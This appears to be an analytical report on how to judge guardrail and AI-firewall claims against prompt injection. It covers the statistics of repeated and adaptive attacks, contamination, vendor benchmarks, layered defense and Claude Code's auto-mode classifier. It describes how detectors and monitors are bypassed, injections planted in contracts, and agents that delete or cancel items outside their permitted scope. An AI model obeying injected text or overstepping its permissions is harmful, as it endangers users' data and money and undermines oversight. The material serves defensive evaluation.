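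The harm done by 10,000 false alarms a day depends on whether people review them or the guardrail blocks the inputs automatically. No security team can read that many alerts, and Axelsson expected staff to lose faith in a system if even half its alarms were false. Automatic blocking spares staff the reading, but 10,000 harmless emails, web pages and tool responses a day never reach the agents. An agent that needs 20 inputs for one task would hit at least one false alarm in 18% of its tasks, if false alarms occur at random. The share of tasks affected can be much higher. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested one detector whose false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of an agent's tasks.

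### Attackers who try again

One missed attack every ten days may seem tolerable, but an attacker who fails once can usually try again. Let *m* be the miss rate, so that the guardrail catches a single attempt with probability 1 − *m*. If the attempts are independent, it catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a detector misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of getting at least one through is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That is an improvement, but it may not help much if attempts are easy to repeat.

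A model may ignore an injection that the guardrail misses, so anyone estimating hijacking risk should set *m* to the success rate of attacks against the whole agent with its guardrail running.

Three published tests provide measurements to compare with the formula. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff of the agency's AI center gave an agent five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products* gives results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers adapted their attempts. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

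| Model | Success rate, one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | About 10% | 5–6% |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula predicts, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over attacks of very different strength. Suppose a test contains ten attacks, one of which works 10% of the time and nine of which never work. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63% will have succeeded after 100 tries of each. But the one good attack will almost certainly have worked by then and the other nine will still have failed, so the actual figure is about 10%. Uneven success rates always push the average below the formula's prediction in this way if the attacker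 doesn't learn between attempts, but a company vulnerable to the one good attack is still at risk.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this unevenness when predicting jailbreak success in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. In their model, the share of harmful requests that still fail after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*^α, where α depends on the attack, the model under attack and the judge that scores the answers. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to about 40% of its previous value. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

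In the same study, one kind of attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore mislead a buyer who will face repeated attempts.

For Claude Opus 4.7, rounding may explain the whole gap between the predicted and measured rates. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 5% to 14% after 100 attempts. The measured 5–6% falls within that range, so these figures don't establish whether the attempts were independent. The risk still rose at least thirtyfold between one attempt and 100. A vendor with the same results could truthfully advertise 99.9% resistance, based on one attempt, or about 94%, based on 100. Anthropic published both figures and told readers that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective".

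Independence can fail in both directions. If a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, sending that text 100 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that this problem nearly spoiled. The researchers had set the model under attack to answer without randomness, so in part of the experiment the hundred attempts per request were nearly identical. They turned the randomness on, reran everything, and now recommend checking how many of a model's responses are distinct. A vendor can also make repeated attempts less useful by suspending accounts after several flagged messages.

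An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, so the true risk can be far higher than the formula's estimate. In NIST's tests, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. NIST staff then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for that particular model, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that they hadn't used to develop it. Using 11% in the formula would have assumed that the attacker never improves.

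### When no attack succeeds

Some vendors report no successful attacks. Some surgeons had similarly reported series of operations without complications, and in 1995 *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, gave them a rule for such results. Statisticians call it the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

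As in the formula for repeated attempts, if attacks succeed at a true rate *p*, the chance of no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, so any higher true rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and for more than about 30 trials this is very close to 3/*n*. For 100 trials, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%.

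The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios count as independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The result is good, and the true rate may well be much lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that. To claim a success rate below 0.1% on this basis, a vendor needs about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes.

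The rule assumes independent events with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, and repeats of one scenario usually don't qualify. Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios 100 times each and no attack succeeds. If all 1,000 trials were independent, the upper limit would be 0.3%. But if an attack's success depends largely on its wording, the repeats add little information and the test is closer to ten trials, for which the exact limit is 26%. The right limit is somewhere between the two, and a buyer can't estimate it without knowing how many different attacks the tester used.

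The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If 3,000 attacks in English emails fail, that sets no limit on the success rate of attacks in Polish web pages, or of methods invented after the test.

A clean result also depends on the tester noticing successful attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none. A tester who reads only an agent's final reply could miss that the agent also forwarded a file.

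### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, which stay the same whatever the product does. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the product responds and tries again. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses both. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know what the defense is and uses one prepared pop-up and landing page for each attack. Its adaptive attacker can query the protected agent for up to ten rounds and use the feedback to refine the attack.

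A defense can stop nearly all attacks in one test and few in another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated methods and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defenses, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

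Developers often build a defense around examples of known attacks, then evaluate it on a fixed test of similar attacks. This is a reasonable way to measure performance in most uses of machine learning, where future inputs resemble past ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that don't. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested attacks in stages. One defense, which rewrites tool responses to remove injections, had a noticeable failure rate only in the last stage, when the attacker knew about the defense and had ten rounds to adapt.

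Fixed tests are still useful because they are inexpensive and repeatable, and they measure how well a product handles known attacks, which many real attackers will use. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. Their own results are also limited, because they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defense was to break. A company can learn something from a fixed test if it mainly expects bored users to try copied attacks, but it should want an adaptive test if its agents can move money.

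"Adaptive" is a vague word in a vendor's report, since it can describe either ten automated rounds or a month of work by experts. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while their human testers collectively broke every case. If a weak attacker fails, the test hasn't shown much. A useful report states who attacked, how many attempts they had and what they could see after each attempt.

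With enough people and attempts, some attack usually succeeds. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model, though the number varied sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones. An attacker can therefore practice on one system and send only the finished attack to another. Suspending accounts after repeated attempts won't prevent this.

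### When the test is in the training data

If some of the examples a classifier learned from are also in the test, its score will be too high, a problem called benchmark contamination. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks and the vendor trained its classifier on 400 of them. The classifier catches all 400, and 70% of the 600 new ones. It scores 820 out of 1,000, or 82%, but on new attacks a customer should expect 70% at best.

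Contamination can happen without exact copies. If the same researchers wrote the training and test examples by the same method, the classifier can learn their habits, such as the phrases they use or where in an email they put the attack. Two detectors with equal scores may then perform quite differently on a customer's data. Liu measured one detector that caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark that resembled its training data and 2.1% on another benchmark, both at a false positive rate of 1%.

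A vendor can tune a product to public tests, as Lakera criticized, without training on them, by trying several versions and releasing the one that scores best. *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, by the testing company Mindgard, suggests that vendors who truthfully deny training on the major benchmarks have almost certainly made sure that their products do well on them. It offers no data for this, but the incentive it describes is real.

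Mindgard advises buyers to ask which datasets a vendor used for training and how far they overlap with the test. Many vendors won't want to answer. A buyer can instead have someone write new attacks, set in the buyer's own emails and tool responses, after the vendor has released the version under test. A cloud vendor receives every input the customer sends, so those attacks are no longer new to it after the first test, and a later retest needs different ones.

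## What published tests of guardrails and AI firewalls found

Few buyers have the staff to write and run their own attacks, so most rely on published tests. Academic researchers mainly test open detectors, which are downloadable classifiers that a company can run itself or build into a guardrail. Many of the published figures for commercial services come from companies selling rival products.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's own inputs

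Liu, of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, asked in October 2026 whether a detector's score on a public test predicts how well it works inside an agent. The study covers 15 open detectors and two general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

Liu used two sets of simulated agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without any model and recorded what the tools returned. The data contained no attacks yet, so every response was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labeled a response as injected if it had changed. A third test, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with instructions hidden in them.

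The table gives results for seven of the detectors. The first three columns of figures show the share of injections each one caught at a false positive rate of 1%, and the last shows how many harmless AgentDojo responses it flagged at its default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
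| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

A detector's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. The BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings had a correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the two agent tests was only 0.28, which could be chance. False positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent tests, but a detector's results on ordinary text did not predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench responses. PIGuard gave its highest possible danger score to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password.

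The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contains 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool responses containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing new ones, so having seen the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs' detector led both agent tests, although Liu found none of the tests' attacks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. A buyer should therefore ask what a product's training inputs looked like, as well as whether they overlap with the test.

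These results cast doubt on an earlier comparison by Mozilla.ai. In November 2025, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection because it had caught 96% of BIPIA's email attacks and 94% of its table attacks. The article also described PIGuard as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through, but the reported precision figures, 79% and 88%, imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless examples.

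Liu used only fixed attacks and describes the detection rates as upper limits, since an attacker who adapted would lower them. Liu also set the detectors' thresholds on the same harmless data used in the test, which slightly favors the detectors. The study includes no commercial services, and only two of the 15 detectors came with enough information to audit their training data.

### Contracts and five word patterns

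Contracts are hard for a detector because they are full of legitimate commands about what each party shall do. They are also a realistic place for an attack, since the other side writes them. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested 11 open detectors on 683 commercial contracts from their company, Ivo AI, which sells AI contract review, and on 510 public contracts. They first ran the detectors on the unmodified contracts to count false alarms, then inserted instructions meant to mislead an AI reviewer into 60 contracts from each collection.

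Most of the detectors read each contract in short chunks, typically 13, and flagged the whole contract if they flagged any chunk. The chance of a false alarm therefore rises with the number of chunks, as it does with the number of inputs in an agent's task.

Two detectors flagged more than 90% of the company's contracts and all of the public ones. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged no clean contracts, but it caught less than 1% of the attacks when the researchers allowed a 1% false positive rate. The first version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.6% of the company's contracts and the second flagged 60.6%, so an update can make a product much worse for a particular use.

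Heimann and colleagues wrote five word patterns as a baseline, using well-known injection phrases, before looking at any results. The patterns flagged at most 0.3% of clean contracts and caught 22% of the attacks. Some detectors caught more and some raised fewer false alarms, but none clearly beat the patterns on both. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 32% of attacks in the public contracts and 38% in the company's own at a 1% false positive rate. Its scores also rose when the researchers inserted harmless clauses, so it was partly detecting that someone had edited the contract. The researchers concluded that none of the 11 detectors was usable for this job.

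Claude Opus 4.8, a large general-purpose model, did far better when prompted to look for text planted to manipulate an automated reader. It flagged no clean contracts and rated every altered contract as more suspicious than its original. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read everything and Opus checked only what Haiku had flagged, the two caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost. Liu's two judges, which were much smaller models, had caught only 54% to 78% of injections in tool responses. The difference supports Red Hat's point that guardrails miss things because they run on small models.

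The study covers only American commercial contracts in English, with attacks that the researchers wrote themselves because real examples are scarce. Most tests concerned a single review question, about service levels. When the researchers switched to a question about confidentiality, three detectors' scores changed considerably. The researchers didn't measure delay, which could rule out using a large model when someone is waiting for an answer.

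### One classifier on six kinds of input

Akinrele and Gowda, at the University of Nottingham, found in May 2026 that the best detector depended on the kind of prompt. They tested detectors they had trained themselves and LLM Guard, the open-source product that lost its maintainer in July. On a standard set of injection prompts, LLM Guard came close to the best F1 score and caught more attacks than the selected rivals at a 5% false positive rate. On a second set, whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, it caught almost no attacks at the same false positive rate. A model that only counts words and word pairs had the best F1 score on the second set, ahead of much larger neural networks.

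LLM Guard's injection scanner in that test ran on ProtectAI v2, the same classifier that appears in the other two studies. Together they give six results for one piece of software:

| Input | Study | False positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard injection prompts | Akinrele and Gowda | 5% | 33% |
| Injection prompts among harmless look-alikes | Akinrele and Gowda | 5% | 0.3% |
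| AgentDojo tool responses | Liu | 1% | 0.5% |
| τ-bench tool responses | Liu | 1% | 10.1% |
| Public contracts | Heimann and colleagues | 1% | 2.0% |
| Ivo AI's contracts | Heimann and colleagues | 1% | 0% |

Part of the difference between the first row and the last four comes from the stricter false positive limit. But the first two rows have the same limit, and the result still falls from a third of attacks to almost none.

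None of the three studies tested commercial services. A vendor that claims its paid product is better than the free ones may be right, but these studies provide no evidence either way.

### An outside test that included Lakera Guard

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including the commercial Lakera Guard, from 17 developers. It measured detection, false positives, delay and cost. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

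Lakera Guard had the highest detection rates for both prompt injections and jailbreaks. It caught 95.6% of injections with a false positive rate of 14.4%, and 95.3% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 81.9%.

The 81.9% figure depends heavily on a labeling rule. Waibl and colleagues counted a harmless request as harmless even when it was wrapped in a jailbreak, such as a cooking question inside a role-play. Lakera could fairly argue that the wrapping is an attempt to manipulate the model and that its product should flag it. The figure doesn't mean that Lakera Guard would block four in five ordinary messages. Settings may matter too, since the results list the product as "lakera-guard_default", which suggests the test used the strict default that Lakera advises against for evaluations. Buyers can still learn that Lakera Guard, as tested, reacted more to the form of a message than to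 the request inside it.

PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections in the same test, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The same detector flagged 29.5% of harmless tool responses in Liu's study and missed nearly all of AgentDojo's injections at a low false positive rate. These results can both be right, because *BELLS-O* used collections of prompts. Waibl and colleagues state that they didn't evaluate agents, multi-turn conversations or real traffic, and that their jailbreak figures come from a single run. The general-purpose models caught at most 69.2% of injections, but the researchers had prompted them to look for harmful content rather than injections.

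The team also found a bias in its own test. In an early run, a small Mistral model led the content moderation ranking by a wide margin, with about 97%. The researchers had generated some of the harmful examples with another Mistral model, and they suspected that the small model was recognizing that model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase those examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. A vendor that generates test attacks with a model related to its own product could get the same advantage without noticing.

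### Vendors that test their rivals

The Chinese company behind DKnownAI Guard compared its product with three competitors in April 2026. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,018 entries from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. The datasets labeled every entry as malicious, but the team relabeled each one by hand and judged that a guardrail should block 852 and allow 166.

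GuardionAI, another vendor, publishes an undated *Prompt Security Leaderboard* that lists eight products, with its own, ModernGuard, first. Four of the other seven, including Lakera Guard, have no scores.

| Product | Attacks caught, Li and colleagues | False positive rate | Attacks caught, *Prompt Security Leaderboard* | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% | – | – |
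| ModernGuard | – | – | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% | No score | No score |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Azure | 83.9% | 14.5% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Google Model Armor | – | – | 10.7% | 4.7% |

Amazon's guardrail caught 87% of attacks in one table and 6% in the other. It did better than Microsoft's in the first table and worse in the second.

The settings probably account for a good part of the gap. Li and colleagues switched on both the harmful-content and prompt-attack filters, and counted an entry as blocked if either kind flagged it. A request for hate speech therefore counted as a success if Amazon's hate filter caught it, even if the prompt-attack filter did not. For Microsoft, they counted any severity above zero. GuardionAI switched on only the injection and jailbreak filters, at medium to medium-high sensitivity. Its table shows much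 lower false positive rates for its rivals, as one would expect from narrower and less sensitive settings.

The two tests also use different data. The DKnownAI test consists of single entries from public collections, which any vendor could have trained on, and many are plain requests for harmful content. GuardionAI's test includes conversations that gradually turn hostile and an automated attacker that refines its attempts, both of which are harder to detect. Neither company ran the rivals under the other's conditions, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from settings and how much from data.

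Labels matter most in the DKnownAI test, because the margins are small. DKnownAI Guard caught 10 more of the 852 attacks than Lakera Guard, and raised one fewer false alarm than Amazon's product on the 166 harmless entries. Relabeling two entries could have put Amazon first on false alarms. The report doesn't state how many people labeled each entry or how often they agreed. In its analysis, the team attributes the false alarms to the difficulty of the data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves", but in the conclusion it writes that Microsoft's false alarms reflect "a common deficiency in current security guardrails". Microsoft's product had eight more false alarms than DKnownAI Guard. Although the report's title refers to agents, the team tested the guardrails by sending them text, and no agent took any action.

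GuardionAI ranks products by F1, which favors those that flag many inputs. ModernGuard caught three times as many attacks as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, but its false positive rate was almost seven times as high and the highest on the leaderboard. The published rates imply that nearly 60% of the test inputs were attacks. In a company's normal traffic, where attacks are rare, ModernGuard's false positive rate of 16.3% would block about one harmless message in six. A fair comparison would first adjust every product to the same false positive rate, as Liu did.

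Each vendor could have come first without cheating. A vendor builds its product around the attacks it considers important, tests on similar ones, and knows its own settings better than its rivals'. It can also choose not to publish a comparison it loses. Waibl and colleagues point out the same pattern in the AI Guardrails Index, where the company Guardrails AI compared 24 systems and its own products came first in most categories.

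Some developers disclose more. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 15 guardrail models, including a new one, and reports the overlap between training and test data. At least 27.1% of its Russian prompt-injection test overlaps with the training data. Disclosing this makes the comparison look less reliable, but it lets readers know which scores to discount. The DKnownAI and GuardionAI comparisons include no similar disclosure.

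### Attackers who adapt

None of the percentages above measure how well a product holds up against a determined attacker who focuses on it. Nasr and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, got past Google's commercial Model Armor more than 90% of the time and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't stop them.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations, learning from each response. It eventually beat every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter had an easier job than most guardrails because the developers knew which secrets to look for, and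 it could not have been used to check whether a payment was legitimate.

Progent, an open-source defense, enforces rules about an agent's tool calls from outside the model. Adaptive attacks by its own developers succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), by the security firm LaunchSafe Research. Developers' tests of their own defenses deserve some suspicion, and LaunchSafe repeated the test with its own attacks and a weaker model. It also points out that an attack can fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying out the malicious task, in which case the defense deserves no credit.

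### "It's only one layer"

Vendors typically respond to results like these by saying that a guardrail is one of several layers and doesn't have to be perfect, because other layers will catch what it misses. Lakera describes its product this way, and Akinrele and Gowda observe that the industry has largely settled on layered defense. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the principle as using several independent controls, each covering the others' failures.

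How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, so the second layer adds nothing.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured where real layers fall between these extremes. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as commands and file changes. A guardrail should have blocked 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

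| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*)

Here *P* is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so together they gave as much protection as about 1.3 independent layers. Four judges gave as much as 1.6 to 1.8 layers, depending on how actions that a judge referred to a person are counted. A judge combined with the rules gave as much as about two. Choosing judges from different vendors helped little.

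A layer's own score was a poor guide to how much it added when combined with other layers. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that a team of three judges had missed. A vendor could truthfully advertise that improvement even to customers who already used those judges and would gain nothing from the extra rules.

The miss rate also depends on whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if it does, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The second figure applies to a company with nobody to review those referrals.

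The near-independence of rules and judges has limits. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cloud and software-deployment cases they weren't written for. Yang detected no connection between the two layers, but this doesn't prove that they are independent, and Yang warns that the result doesn't apply to adaptive attackers. Someone who knows both layers can search for an action that both miss, however small the average overlap, so Nasr and colleagues' success against combined detectors is to be expected.

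The argument that guardrails are only one layer of defense is stronger when another layer enforces rules outside the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates guardrails with and without such rules. Guardrails alone reduced the success rate of a single attack from 62.8% to 6.6%. But attackers who had up to 25 attempts always succeeded, and did as much damage as with no defense. This result partly follows from the simulation's assumption that guardrails weaken with repeated attempts. Rules enforced outside the model reduced the average damage from those repeated attacks from 6.69 to 0.23 on a ten-point scale. Adding guardrails to the rules cut the success rate of single attacks to 0.3%. In the worst case, where the attacker controls the model completely, attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time whether or not guardrails were added to the rules. Adding guardrails also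 reduced the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks by 4.5%.

A guardrail in front of a boundary can therefore be worth buying, because it stops many ordinary attacks and the boundary limits the damage from the rest. For example, if the purchasing agent from the first section can pay only approved suppliers, an injection the guardrail misses may lead to no more than an embarrassing email. But if the agent can pay anyone, nothing except the guardrail protects the money, and the vendor can't justify missing one attack in ten by saying the product is "one layer" of defense.

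False alarms also add up across layers, because any one layer can block a harmless input. Two guardrails that each wrongly flag 1% of inputs will together wrongly flag up to 2%. And the layers can all miss the same kind of attack. The survey divides agent attacks into 28 combinations of system layer and timescale, and finds no published defense for seven of them, three of which contain documented attacks.

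A vendor that gives this reply is relying on other controls, so a buyer can ask which ones, who supplies them, and whether anyone has tested them together with the guardrail. The reply also narrows the vendor's claim, so Check Point can't use it to excuse a missed attack and still promise on its sales page that customers will be "Fully Protected".

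## Claude Code's auto mode and a test with no successful attacks

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions instead. Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, an outside test in which no attack succeeded, and its own caveats. Academics and a security researcher have published much worse results, so outsiders can compare the claims with the evidence in unusual detail.

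### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the system on 25 March 2026 in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users were approving 93% of permission requests, and many had probably stopped reading them. They could avoid the requests by using a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or by turning off permission checks altogether. Auto mode was meant as a middle way. It sorts actions into three tiers:

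1. It allows actions that only read or search, and those that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those changes later.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier is a language model, initially Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It left out the files and pages so that text injected into them couldn't reach the classifier. A fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. After a block, the agent looks for another way to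 do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

A separate detector scans what the agent's tools return and adds a warning for the agent if the text looks like an injection.

Auto mode relies on a classifier model to judge each risky action, so it reduces the risk of harm but can't guarantee that every harmful action is blocked. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that overstep while trying to help, such as one that deletes shared work when asked to tidy up. Anthropic expected the same checks to stop many hijacked agents too.

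### The first error rates

Anthropic measured auto mode on three sets of data:

| Data | Size | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real actions in which the agent overstepped | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" and said that in a typical miss, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. None of the three sets measured how often a prompt injection succeeds from start to finish.

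The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to each tool call, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a session. Anthropic later reported that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and called this "evidence it's doing real work". It may be, but false alarms alone would produce that figure if sessions averaged about 26 calls.

### 128 ambiguous requests

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but often an unclear scope, covering four routine jobs: deleting old code branches (separate lines of work on the same program), canceling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and environment to determine which items the agent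 could touch. They placed similar items that the agent had to leave alone beside the permitted ones.

They judged each action separately and counted a miss when auto mode allowed an action that affected something outside the permitted set. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe.

| Route | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which the classifier never checks | 51 | 51 | 100% |
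| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The 81% miss rate depends partly on how the researchers built the simulation. Files in the project folder stood in for real systems, so the agent could "delete" a stored item by editing a list. At most companies that edit wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage, though it could do damage where project files control live infrastructure. The file-deletion job produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate is 64% (37 of 58), which is still high.

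In March, Anthropic gave "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of requests where auto mode would block an agent that went too far. In Ji and colleagues' tests involving branches and jobs, auto mode allowed 34 of 54 unsafe actions. It caught commands that affected many items at once, like the one in Anthropic's branch example, more often than precise commands aimed at the wrong item.

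The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 38 when it ran with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately tested the hardest cases. They describe the 17% as a rate on "production traffic", which makes it sound more reliable than a figure based on 52 selected actions. Their own study used one agent model and one run per request, with another Claude model as the judge. A human who checked 50 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 44. The 81% isn't a good estimate of how often auto mode will miss dangerous actions in ordinary work, but the 17% isn't reliable either for users whose agents often work near other people's files and jobs.

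### No success in 720 attempts

On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Many people who never chose auto mode now depend on it.

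The announcement included a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's similar Auto-review mode, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change that result.

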